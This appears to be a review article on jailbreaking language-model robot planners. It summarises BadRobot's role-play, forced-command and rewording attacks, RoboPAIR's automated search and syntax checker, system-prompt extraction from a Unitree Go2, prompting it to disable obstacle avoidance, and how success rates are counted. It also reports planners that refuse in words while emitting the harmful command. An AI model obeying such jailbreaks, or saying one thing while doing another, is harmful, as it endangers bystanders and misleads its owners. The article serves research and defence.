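# Jailbreaks that make robot-controlling language models produce executable plans

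## How language models control robots, and what a jailbreak must achieve

Some robots use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn spoken or typed requests in ordinary language into sequences of commands. This spares the user from programming and lets one robot handle requests that its makers never foresaw. It also gives the robot a weakness that chatbots have. People have found many ways to word a request so that a language model does what its developer trained it to refuse, which security researchers call jailbreaking. When the model controls a robot, the result can be physical movement rather than text.

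An attacker who jailbreaks a robot's language model needs a plan that the robot can execute. This requirement hardly matters with a chatbot, whose harmful answer is complete once it is on the screen. For a plan to work, the robot must have the functions it calls, the steps must be in a workable order, and the objects must be where the plan assumes. A harmless request shows where such plans can fail.

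### From request to motion

*POEX* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot design with a perception module, a planning module and an execution module. It describes the design using an example much like telling a robot arm at a table to "put the cup on the plate".

In the first stage, perception, a microphone picks up the voice and speech-recognition software turns it into text. A camera records the table in colour and depth, and an object detector reduces the image to a list of names: plate, cup.

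The text and the list go to the planner, which is the language model that turns a request into a sequence of robot commands. The planner also receives a standing text from the developer, the system prompt. It tells the model that its job is to write code for a robot arm, and it comes with sample requests, each next to the right commands. The planner continues the pattern:

```
composer("grasp the cup")
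composer("move to 5cm on the plate")
composer("open gripper")
```

Each line is a call to the robot interface (or API), the fixed list of functions that the planner may use. The basic actions in that list are called primitives. The arm that Lu and colleagues describe has five primitives: grasp an object, move somewhere, rotate the gripper, open the gripper, and return to the default pose. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog with 24 primitives, including walking, sitting down and rolling over.

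The execution module then discards any lines that do not conform. It converts the rest into displacements along each axis and degrees of rotation, which the motors carry out. In many systems, the camera then takes a new image and the planner revises its plan. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop that runs until the robot reaches its goal.

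Three research systems from 2022 and 2023 set the pattern for using language models to control robots. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google, 2022) showed that a model trained to complete computer code could write robot programs with loops and conditions, such as "keep moving right until the camera finds the apple". The software inspects each program before running it and rejects import statements and a few other risky commands. This check protects the computer but doesn't cover what the program will make the arm do.

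*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) addressed a different problem, which is that a model may plan actions the robot can't perform or use objects that aren't there. Asked to microwave salmon, it may sensibly begin by taking the fish out of a grocery bag, although the robot has no "take out" action and the kitchen has no bag. *ProgPrompt* therefore wrote the prompt as the opening of a Python program that imports the available actions and lists the objects present. In a simulated household, 90% of the actions planned by the best version were executable, but only 40% of the runs reached every goal. With plain-prose prompts and a somewhat weaker model, 36% of the actions were executable and no run reached every goal. The tasks were harmless chores and the planner was cooperative, so in 2022 plans often failed even without an attack.

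That figure is out of date. When Lu and colleagues gave ten commercial models simple, harmless tasks, between 94% and 100% of the resulting plans were correct.

The third system, VoxPoser, dropped most ready-made movements. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered it impractical for a language model to write motor signals as text, because the signals change too fast and in too many dimensions, so their model writes code that assigns values to cells in a three-dimensional grid of the space around the robot. If the request is to open a drawer and watch out for the vase, the cells near the handle get high values and the cells near the vase get low ones. A conventional motion planner finds a path through the grid and recomputes it five times a second. The part that sets up the grid for each sub-task is called the "composer", which is probably where the word in the cup plan comes from.

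Later systems have kept the basic idea. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) traces the development from Code as Policies to designs that convert the generated program into a more restricted controller before it runs.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and levels of access

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements of its answers, until it declines certain kinds of request. Robey and colleagues describe this step as a core component of the most trustworthy commercial models. The trained model tends to refuse harmful requests, but this can fail when the wording is unusual. Recognising harmful requests is harder when the model controls a robot, because the harm depends on the robot's surroundings. The same command to walk forward is harmless in an empty room but dangerous when a person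 is in the way.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do something its safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or a role. Others append a string of words found by a search program, which uses the model's internals to estimate which word change will help most. Others use a second language model to reword the request until the target complies. These methods were developed for chatbots, where the goal is text. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey by Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), reports that on robots they often produce plans with logical errors or with functions that do not exist. Lu and colleagues add that a role-play story can conflict with the role in the system prompt, so that the planner no longer keeps to its assigned role of writing robot code.

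Jailbreaks are one of several kinds of attack on robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places them at the planning stage. Other attacks target cameras and other sensors, such as small visual changes that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign.

How much an attacker can do depends on how much of the system is open to view. Robey and colleagues distinguish three levels:

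- In a white-box attack the attacker has everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the robot interface. Their example is Dolphins, a self-driving model whose weights anyone can download.
- In a grey-box attack the attacker knows part of the system. Their example is a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker could read the system prompt and knew the architecture, but could not adjust the sensors or bypass the interface to reach the conventional control software.
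- In a black-box attack the attacker can only send requests. The Go2 is the example here, since it takes them by voice and its maker keeps the rest closed.

The survey by Huang and colleagues rates white-box attacks as the most powerful and the least practical, because they presuppose an insider or a leak. Black-box attacks are the most common in practice, but they need a lot of trial and error. That costs more with a robot than with a chatbot, since bystanders can watch the failures. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, therefore speak of "no-box" access, for an attacker who can talk to the robot like any other user and cannot afford a long series of queries. (The survey treats the two terms as synonyms.)

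The levels of access are not fully separate, because an attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open model and then try it on a closed one, as Lu and colleagues do. A white-box result can therefore matter even for a robot whose planner is private.

### Five hurdles

Lu and colleagues grade the planner's output on two five-point scales, one for harmless tasks and one for harmful tasks. The two scales together, plus the movement itself, give five hurdles between a harmful request and a harmful act:

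1. The planner accepts the request.
2. The plan serves the harmful aim. (A planner can accept and then write something harmless instead.)
3. Every call in the plan exists in the robot interface.
4. The order and the positions make sense.
5. The machine completes the motion.

A plan is executable if it meets the conditions on calls, order and positions. A jailbreak against a chatbot doesn't have to meet those conditions or produce motion. The cup plan can fail at any of these points.

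Suppose the planner writes `place_on("cup", "plate")`, but the interface has no `place_on` function. The checker discards the line, or the program stops with an error. Robey and colleagues found that PAIR, an attack built for chatbots, often led to invented functions of this kind. However, the software of Liang and colleagues detects function names it does not recognise and has the model write the missing functions using existing ones. It could build `place_on` from grasping, moving and opening the gripper, and then run the plan. An invented function stops such a system for good only when it requires something the hardware cannot do.

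If the last two of the three original calls are swapped, the robot grasps the cup, opens the gripper, and then moves to the plate. Every call is valid, but the cup stays where it was and the gripper reaches the plate empty. A wrong position can also make a plan of valid calls fail. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a planner that has to add sugar to milk has the robot release the sugar five centimetres to the right of the milk. Singh and colleagues guard against some of these errors with checks inside the plan. Before the robot puts an object down, the program tests whether the hand is holding it, and if not, the robot goes back and picks it up. Robot builders want such checks for ordinary reliability, but the checks, and better planners in general, would help a harmful plan just as much.

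Finally, a robot can fail even when the plan is perfect. Suppose the camera misjudges the cup's position by a finger's width, so the gripper closes on the rim and the cup slips. Nobody could have found this failure by reading the plan. When Lu and colleagues ran their attack on physical robots, most of the failures were missed grasps or wrongly located objects, and the plans seldom caused them.

A robot can cause harm even when a plan fails. For example, it may drop a cup and break it. A count of successful attacks leaves out such accidents if the attacker did not ask for that damage.

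The middle of this list applies only to robots whose planner writes commands. Vision-language-action models, a newer type, turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. They write no code, so they can't invent a function, and a checker has no written plan to read. Turning words into physical movement is still difficult, but the model itself does it. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code, separates these systems from code-writing robots for that reason. Results for one type should not be assumed to hold for the other without new tests.

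### What the percentages count

Two rates measure how often jailbreaks clear these hurdles. The acceptance rate is the share of harmful requests that the planner does not refuse. The execution success rate is the share of all harmful requests that yield a harmful plan the robot could run or, in physical trials, did run.

Suppose a planner receives 100 harmful requests and refuses 40. It answers 10 with a harmless substitute, 20 with harmful plans that cannot work, and 30 with harmful plans that can. The acceptance rate is 60% and the execution success rate is 30%. The acceptance rate alone makes the planner look more dangerous than it is, because it counts the 10 harmless substitutes as acceptances.

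Most papers report an "attack success rate", but the term has several meanings. Huang and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on action-level manipulation, count an attack as successful once it gets past the safeguards. Their "task success rate" is the share of those successful attacks that lead to the intended physical result. In the imaginary case, the two rates would be 60% and 50%, and multiplying them gives the 30% of all attempts that lead to that result. Lu and colleagues also report a "task success rate", but they measure it on harmless tasks.

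| Work | Name of the measure | What counts as success | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | execution success rate | a harmful plan the robot could run, or did run | all harmful requests |
| Lu and colleagues | attack success rate | the answer passes the test that came with the chatbot attack | all harmful requests |
| Robey and colleagues | attack success rate | a written driving plan, executed actions or a physical act, depending on the robot | all attempts |
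| Zhang and colleagues | manipulate success rate | the prompt leads to malicious actions | all prompts |
| Huang and colleagues | attack success rate | the input gets past the safeguards | all inputs |
| Huang and colleagues | task success rate | the intended physical outcome | only inputs that got past the safeguards |

Even within one row, "attack success rate" can have different meanings. Lu and colleagues tried three chatbot attacks and judged each by its own test of success. One test checks whether the answer begins with a particular phrase, another uses a trained classifier to grade answers from full refusal to full compliance, and the third has a language model score answers out of ten. None of them checks whether a robot could run the result. With the planner Qwen-2.5-7B, one attack had an attack success rate of 0% and an execution success rate of 33%, while another had 32% and 0.2%.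 Because the two rates can differ this much in either direction, attack success rate is not a rough substitute for execution success rate.

Jailbreak studies in general, not only those on robots, also differ in how they count success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies give each request a single try, while others count a success if any of several hundred tries works. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²), the number used in a published comparison they examine. They also gave the chatbot version of Llama 2 undisguised harmful requests, 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of that model, the best elaborate jailbreak reached 88%, as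 scored by a similar but not identical judge.

A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge errs towards "harmful" on one model and towards "harmless" on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

If one robot paper reports an attack success rate of 90% and another reports 60%, the first attack is not necessarily stronger, nor the second robot safer. Differences within a single paper are more reliable, as long as the requests, the number of tries and the judge stay the same, and the judge doesn't make more errors on one system than on the other.

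## Mid-2024: robots that refuse in words but still produce the action

Before 2024, it seemed reasonable to expect a robot to refuse harmful orders if its planner was a commercial language model, because developers had trained these models to refuse requests for harmful text. Zhang and colleagues describe an expectation that robots with advanced language models would follow commands without breaking Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids injuring people, but they note that there was little research on whether this was true. The usual safety tests could not settle the question because they looked at text. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, nearly all of which measured only what a model writes.

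In July 2024 Zhang and colleagues posted the paper *BadRobot*, which appeared the next year at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that a planner could refuse a harmful request in its spoken reply but issue the command to carry it out in the same output. They describe their tests on two robot arms as the first successful jailbreak of a real-world robot.

### Three weaknesses and three attacks

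Most harmful requests in existing collections are for forbidden text, so a robot that complies only talks. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote 277 requests for physical acts, covering physical harm, privacy violations, pornography, fraud, illegal activities, hateful conduct and sabotage. They built a typical planner and ran it with five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the commercial model Yi-vision, and the small open model LLaVA-1.5-7B.

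Jailbreak prompts written for chatbots made harmful requests less likely to succeed. Without a jailbreak, 25% of the requests to GPT-4-turbo led to a harmful action. With 100 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites, the rate fell to roughly 15% or less for each of five types of prompt. Zhang and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, attribute this to a conflict between the jailbreak prompts and the robot role in the system prompt.

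They then devised three attacks of their own, each aimed at a different weakness. All three need only "no-box" access.

- The planner is a chatbot model underneath, so it inherits the chatbot's jailbreaks. The role-play attack (the paper calls it "contextual jailbreak") uses a fictional setting in which the model remains a robot, which avoids the clash of roles.
- The planner's spoken reply and its commands can disagree. The forced-command attack ("safety misalignment") adds a demand for output in the full prescribed format, commands included.
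- The planner can fail to recognise a harmful act described in neutral words. In the rewording attack ("conceptual deception"), GPT-4 removes the alarming words from the request but keeps the motion and its target.

The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful action.

| Planner | Plain request | Role-play | Forced command | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
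| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |

The paper mistakenly gives the average increase as 194% to 216%, depending on the attack. Those figures are the new rates as a percentage of the old ones, so the attacks roughly doubled the rate. Role-play was much less effective on GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to frequent patching of known jailbreaks. The forced-command attack worked best on that model.

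Requests for sabotage, such as hiding a key or spilling water on electronics, succeeded 54% to 79% of the time without a jailbreak, perhaps because few of their words sound dangerous.

The rewording attack creates that situation on purpose. Suppose a household robot has instructions never to water the cactus. The planner may refuse "water the cactus" but accept "tilt the jug over the green pot", even though the arm would make the same movement. Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on written text have a weak grasp of physical consequences. When they trained LLaVA further on experience from a virtual environment, the success rate of rewording fell from 60% to 49%, which fits that explanation. But the other two attacks became slightly more successful, and the researchers suspect the extra training undid some of the model's safety training.

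### A refusal in one field and a command in the other

The disagreement between reply and command arises from the format of the planner's output. A chatbot returns a text for a person to read. The planner in *BadRobot* returns a text for a program to read, with two labelled fields. The `function` field holds a list of calls to the robot interface, and the `response` field holds a short reply to the user. Suppose the owner has told the robot never to move a certain blue cup, and a visitor asks it to put the cup on the shelf. The planner might produce this:

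```
{
  "function": ["vlm_move('put the blue cup on the shelf')"],
  "response": "Sorry, I'm not allowed to move the blue cup."
}
```

The software sends the `response` to a speech synthesiser and the `function` list to the arm's controller. The visitor hears an apology while the arm puts the cup on the shelf. A person would take the apology as cancelling the command, but the software does not, so the arm stays still only if the `function` list is empty.

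Zhang and colleagues give an example of GPT-3.5-turbo refusing a violent request in words but still producing the action. They suggest this happens partly because safety training uses far more ordinary language than code, so models get much more practice at declining in words than at leaving out a command. They also think that models handle the syntax of code better than its meaning, and that safe code is harder to define than a safe answer.

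The system prompt probably contributes too. In the prompt they print for their arm, every sample output contains at least one call, so there is no example of a refusal with an empty list. The samples also put the `function` field first, so a model that follows them writes the command before the reply. The order can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the GPT-3.5-turbo output the refusal comes first and the command still follows.

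Stronger models sometimes refuse with a plain sentence and no fields. This protects the robot because the software finds no list to run. The forced-command attack targets these refusals by requiring the model to use the format, which brings the command field back.

A filter that reads only the reply would pass such an output as safe, and a researcher who counts refusals in the text would count it as a success for the model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a check that compares the meaning of the reply and action fields. With LLaVA as the planner, the check cut the success rate of the forced-command attack from 36% to 21%, the largest drop among the three attacks. The rewording attack's success rate fell only from 60% to 58%, because the planner usually agrees in words as well, so the two fields match and the check doesn't flag the output.

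The remaining 21% is hard to interpret because the success rates count harmful actions whatever the model replied. In some of the forced-command successes, it may have said "okay". The paper shows that a model can refuse in words and still produce the action, but its rates don't measure how often this happens.

Better counts are available for software agents, which call functions to look up records or send documents much as a robot's planner calls primitives. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models of early 2026 forbidden tasks in fields such as finance and law, most of them with a jailbreak. When the system prompt urged the models to use their tools, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times but also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its refusals. Safety instructions in the prompt made this less common, but 219 such cases remained across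 the six models.

This result has two limitations. The researchers scored the text only after all the calls had finished, so a model may sometimes have looked first and declined afterwards. Also, most of the forbidden calls came with no refusal. But the pattern does not depend on jailbreaks. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that open models given plain harmful requests also decline in words after issuing the call.

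Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked for a cause inside five open models. They ran matching requests once as chat and once with tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the run with tools. They then measured a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, as one would expect if refusal training only partly carries over to actions. Restoring it to its chat level removed 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model stopped calling tools. The weaker pattern is therefore only part of the explanation.

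These agents handled records rather than objects, so their percentages can't be used as estimates for robots. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports a more recent test with robot arms, in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 generation of models never refused a task in the recorded episodes, even in words and even when the task was explicitly harmful. Between 72% and 94% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

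### Which plans a robot actually ran

The percentages in the table for *BadRobot* come from the planner's output alone, with no robot attached. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade each output for harmfulness from 1 to 5, telling it to give the action more weight than the reply. Neither measure tests whether the plan would work.

The paper's robot interface makes this a serious gap. For tasks too complex for the listed functions, the system prompt lets the planner call `action()` with a description in ordinary words, such as `action('clean the table')`. The planner doesn't have to invent a function, because `action()` is always available, but the call doesn't specify how to clean the table. If a planner copies a harmful request into `action()`, the output has the form of a command but no steps for carrying it out. The paper defines success as a prompt that leads to malicious actions,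 which doesn't clearly exclude this case.

Zhang and colleagues next attacked four published systems in simulation: Code as Policies, ProgPrompt, VoxPoser and Visual Programming, which edits and labels images and does not control a robot. On Code as Policies, the attacks raised the success rate by an average of 60 percentage points. The samples were small. ProgPrompt received eight requests, VoxPoser seven, and Code as Policies either ten, according to the main text, or four, according to an appendix.

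On ProgPrompt, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the system did not reject the request and attempted it in some way, even if it could not finish. They defend this by arguing that future robots will manage more complex commands. Even so, this criterion makes the ProgPrompt result closer to an acceptance rate than an execution success rate. Visual Programming was the least susceptible of the four, which the researchers credit to its design, in which separate components each check their own part of the task.

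The physical trials are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues used two six-jointed arms, a UR3e and a myCobot 280, with speech recognition, a depth camera and GPT-4-turbo as the planner. They tried each attack on 35 requests, five from each category. On average, the arm executed a matching action in 68.57% of the attempts (equivalent to 24 of 35), compared with 22.85% (8 of 35) for plain requests. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

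The arm did move in these trials, although the paper doesn't specify how complete an action had to be to count. The authors concede that, besides the right wording, real harm would require a suitable object left within the arm's reach and a robot without basic safety monitoring.

### Repeating the attacks

Lu and colleagues repeated the three attacks as baselines for their own attack, using 150 harmful tasks and three small open models. Their scoring was much stricter because a plan also had to be executable, and their system prompt included safety rules, which the prompt printed in *BadRobot* does not. Each cell gives the acceptance rate followed by the execution success rate.

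| Request | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7% / 3% | 32% / 31% | 51% / 44% |
| Role-play | 0% / 0% | 13% / 11% | 15% / 13% |
| Forced command | 17% / 11% | 95% / 41% | 63% / 44% |
| Rewording | 6% / 2% | 50% / 32% | 69% / 37% |

The attacks' execution success rates range from 0% to 44%. Role-play, the strongest attack on GPT-4-turbo in the original study, did worse than a plain request on all three models. The forced-command attack had the highest execution success rate of the three attacks on Llama, Ministral and Qwen, though on Qwen it only matched the plain request. On Ministral, the forced-command attack nearly always produced commands, but fewer than half of the accepted requests yielded a harmful plan that the robot could run.

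The lower rates Lu and colleagues found don't show that the original *BadRobot* rates were wrong, because the models, tasks, prompt and scoring all differed. Their planner writes only lines of code, and they count any plan as an acceptance, so their results could not show a spoken refusal alongside a working command. They were also presenting a rival attack, which gave them a reason to be content with a weak baseline.

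*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model made for robots. Across six sets of images and requests, the model accepted 29% to 99% of the reworded requests, 1% to 47% of those with role-play and 1% to 30% of those with the forced-command attack. The researchers had it answer only "okay" or "deny", so these figures measure only acceptance, and the model produced no command that could contradict its answer. The one-word answers also don't show whether the reworded requests would still have led to the harm.

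In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the plans in a household simulator with GPT-4o as the planner. Without a guardrail, role-play led to the harm in 55% of cases, the forced-command attack in 48% and rewording in 32%. A different attack worked best in each of the three later studies, so a defence built against the most successful attack in one study could easily miss the one that works best on another robot.

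## October 2024: testing whether the generated code would run on the robot

Most of the success rates in *BadRobot* came from reading the planner's output, so they do not show how many of the plans a robot could have carried out. In October 2024, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania included a check for this in RoboPAIR, their program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. It scores each answer once for whether it complies with the harmful request and once for whether its code calls functions that the robot has.

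RoboPAIR succeeded in every trial on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a robot dog sold to the public. The researchers call the attack on the robot dog the first successful jailbreak of a deployed commercial robot. *BadRobot* also used commercial robot arms, but Zhang and colleagues had built the planner themselves.

### Why a chatbot attack did poorly on robots

RoboPAIR is a modified version of PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a 2023 attack in which one language model tries to jailbreak another. An attacker model writes a prompt and the target model answers. A third model, the judge, scores the answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The attacker model then receives its prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new prompt. The loop ends when the score is high enough or the attack reaches its limit on rounds.

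PAIR works without access to the target model's weights. Its prompts are ordinary sentences, so a person can speak them to a voice-controlled robot, which would be hard with a string of random characters.

PAIR did fairly well against chatbots. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a success rate of 50% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 73% on Google's Gemini, usually within a few dozen queries. PAIR seldom worked on Llama 2 or Anthropic's Claude models.

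Robey and colleagues give two reasons why PAIR suits robots less well than chatbots. Its prompts tend to ask for information, such as a tutorial or a story, when the attacker needs commands. When the planner writes code, the code often doesn't fit the robot or its surroundings. It may call functions that the interface lacks, or send the robot through a barrier.

Suppose the owner of a robot dog has told it to stay out of the kitchen, and a visitor wants it to go in. A prompt in PAIR's style might ask for a story about a dog that slips into a kitchen. The robot won't move if the planner just writes the story, or if it writes a call to `enter_kitchen()`, a function that doesn't exist. A judge that checks only for forbidden content could give both answers a high score.

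PAIR's results on the wheeled robot fit this explanation well. It succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials, all on the task of covertly watching people and describing them. A description is information, so a chatbot attack could get it. PAIR failed every trial of the other six tasks, which the researchers attributed to misuse of the robot's interface.

### What RoboPAIR added

RoboPAIR gives the attacker model the list of functions in the robot interface, along with example prompts that ask for code using those functions. It also tells the judge to consider whether the answer contains code. It adds another language model, the "syntax checker", which scores the answer from 1 to 10 according to how many of the functions it uses are on the robot's list. The search stops early only if both the judge's score and the syntax checker's score are high enough.

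The name "syntax checker" promises more than the component does. It doesn't run the code or parse it as a compiler would. It is GPT-4 with instructions to compare function names with a list and to ignore everything else. Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a check on physical limits such as obstacles in the robot's way, but the printed instructions contain nothing of the kind. They also award the highest mark to an answer with no code at all. In the kitchen example, the marks would be as follows:

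| Planner's output | Mark from the code check | Does the dog enter the kitchen? |
|---|---|---|
| a story about a dog in a kitchen, without code | highest | no |
| `enter_kitchen()` | lowest | no |
| `walking(distance=+3)`, with the kitchen behind the dog | highest | no |
| `start_rotate(angle=+180)`, then `walking(distance=+3)` | highest | yes, if the door is open |

The judge should reject the story because it checks for code, but no step in the loop detects the walk in the wrong direction. The two scores cover three of the five hurdles between a harmful request and a harmful act: whether the planner accepts the request, whether its plan has a harmful aim, and whether the functions it calls exist. Whether the order and positions make sense becomes clear only when the robot moves.

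### The trials

Robey and colleagues chose seven harmful tasks for each system and tried each method five times per task, which makes 35 trials per method.

Dolphins, NVIDIA's self-driving model, takes a short video of a road and a written request. Its seven tasks were dangerous manoeuvres, such as ignoring a red light or hitting a barrier. The Jackal's planner, GPT-4o, received a partial map of the robot's surroundings. The Unitree Go2, a robot dog that costs from $3,500, has a voice mode that passes the user's words to a GPT model. The Jackal and the Go2 were both tested on a second set of seven tasks, which included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and colliding with a person.

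RoboPAIR needs a list of the robot's functions, which Unitree doesn't publish for the Go2. The researchers got the list by asking the robot to recite its system prompt. They then gave that prompt to OpenAI's models, ran the search on them as a stand-in for the robot, and read the finished jailbreaks to the real Go2 through its phone app. Most of the failed attempts therefore never reached the robot.

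The table compares RoboPAIR with PAIR and three simpler methods. A direct request states the harmful task openly. "Asking again" means repeating the request with less detail in the same conversation after a refusal. The fixed template is a hand-written jailbreak with the task inserted.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5/35 | 1/35 | 3/35 |
| Asking again with less detail | 35/35 | 32/35 | 34/35 |
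| Fixed template | 33/35 | 30/35 | 31/35 |
| PAIR | 9/35 | 5/35 | 17/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 | 35/35 |

The Go2 figure for PAIR comes from a search against GPT-3.5, which was the robot's answer when the researchers asked what model it used. In case that answer was wrong, they repeated the search against GPT-4. PAIR then succeeded in 13 of 35 trials, and RoboPAIR again succeeded in all 35.

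PAIR succeeded 17 times on the Go2, a rate of 49%, almost exactly its rate against GPT-3.5 as a chatbot. The tasks and scoring differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But it means that the case for PAIR being unsuited to robots rests mainly on the results for Dolphins and the Jackal. On the Go2, the simpler methods did strikingly better than PAIR.

### Combining permitted actions

A jailbreak lets an attacker combine a robot's permitted actions in an order and a place that the maker never intended, but it doesn't give the robot new abilities. No prompt can make the Go2 pick up a cup, because it has no gripper and no function for grasping. Robey and colleagues found that the Go2's existing primitives were enough for all seven tasks.

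The Go2's system prompt lets the model combine actions freely and gives the example of dancing by turning in circles, wagging the tail and then nodding. Nearly all of the 24 functions are harmless on their own, but reviewing them one by one, which a manufacturer could do in an afternoon, can't establish that the robot is safe. There are 13,824 possible sequences of three (24³), before counting different distances and angles, and whether a sequence does harm depends on what is in the room.

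The researchers showed this more directly with what they call an API jailbreak. They read out a definition of a new function and had the robot run it. The function only combined existing ones, so the interface stayed the same. This worked in all 35 trials without any automated search.

This limit on the attacker holds only if the planner can't access anything beyond the interface. In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in *Skynet Starter Kit* that they had gotten the voice agent of another Unitree robot, the G1 humanoid, to run commands on the robot's operating system.

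The Go2's functions include tail-wagging, dancing and a switch for obstacle avoidance, the system that stops the robot from walking into things. The researchers found that they could prompt the planner to turn this system off, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in its path.

The obvious remedy is to deny the language model access to such functions. An owner may sometimes have good reason to turn avoidance off, for instance in tall grass that the sensors register as a wall, but a button on the robot would be enough for that. The Jackal is closer to this design, since its planner can't access the sensors or the conventional control software.

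*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a security audit of the Go2, likewise recommends isolating safety-critical movement from the user-facing parts of the system. The audit also found that isolating movement from the language model isn't enough, because any malicious app on the owner's phone could bypass the model and send the robot forged movement commands through Unitree's own app.

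A locked avoidance system also would not prevent most of the harms in the trials. Only two of the seven tasks for the Jackal and the Go2, the collision and knocking over a shelf, require the robot to hit something. Navigation software could prevent a third, entering a forbidden zone, by enforcing a boundary. The other four, such as blocking an exit or watching people covertly, consist of movements and pictures that are fine in most other situations. Robey and colleagues therefore call for filters that set hard physical limits and also take the robot's surroundings into account. Setting physical limits is ordinary engineering, but accounting for the surroundings is much harder, because the filter would have to recognise that the door behind the robot is an emergency exit and that people need it.

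### Did the code check make the difference?

It would be natural to conclude that checking the code is what made RoboPAIR succeed where PAIR had failed. The paper doesn't establish this. RoboPAIR has new instructions for the attacker model, new instructions for the judge and the code check, and the researchers introduced them all together. They report no run of RoboPAIR without the code check and no run of PAIR with the list of functions. The appendix of additional experiments covers something else, namely whether the Go2 can keep a codeword secret. (It kept the word in all 25 direct attempts and gave it away in all 25 attempts with the fixed template.)

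The other evidence in the paper suggests that the check mattered less than the attacker's knowledge of the robot. On Dolphins, RoboPAIR's first prompt usually worked. The attacker model had not yet received either score, so the improvement over PAIR must have come mostly from the new instructions. Dolphins also has no interface in the usual sense, only a handful of driving actions such as accelerating and turning. The paper includes instructions for the code check on the Jackal and the Go2, but not for Dolphins.

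The check could help more on the Jackal, because PAIR's failures there came from misusing the interface. But an attacker model that is given the function names and uses them in its requests would also avoid many of these errors. A run without the check would have shown, with little extra work, how much the check contributed.

Asking again is a bigger challenge to RoboPAIR's importance. It uses no attacker model, no scores and no knowledge of the interface, and it succeeded in 32 to 35 of 35 trials. RoboPAIR succeeded in three more trials on the Jackal, one more on the Go2 and the same number on Dolphins, even though it had several rounds to find a good prompt and the person asking again used a fixed wording. Robey himself asks whether algorithms like RoboPAIR are even necessary in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, a blog post about the work.

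The survey by Huang and colleagues lists computing requirements and the need for considerable access to the target among RoboPAIR's limitations. This is a fair criticism of the algorithm, but these limitations should not reassure a robot's owner much if a second, vaguer sentence works nearly as well.

However, asking again is an odd kind of jailbreak, because for four of the seven Go2 tasks the second request was only to walk forward one metre, which robots should almost always do when asked. The planner's mistake, if it was one, was failing to connect the command with the harmful purpose the user had just stated. A sensible attacker would leave that purpose out of the conversation, and the planner could then find out what was ahead only by calling a function to look through the camera.

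The planners usually refused when the wording of a request described a harm, but they could not reliably recognise harm that the wording left out. This narrower reading fits the data better than Robey and colleagues' conclusion that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". The Go2's system prompt contains no rule about harmful requests and states that "executing commands correctly has absolute priority", so the refusals that did occur presumably came from OpenAI's general safety training.

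### What counted as a success

The three columns of the results table measure different things. Dolphins writes text and no car moved, so a success in its column is a written plan that would be dangerous if a vehicle followed it. Some of the printed plans are only a sentence or two long, and one consists of three short steps. The Dolphins figure is closer to an acceptance rate than to an execution success rate, in the terms used for planners that write commands.

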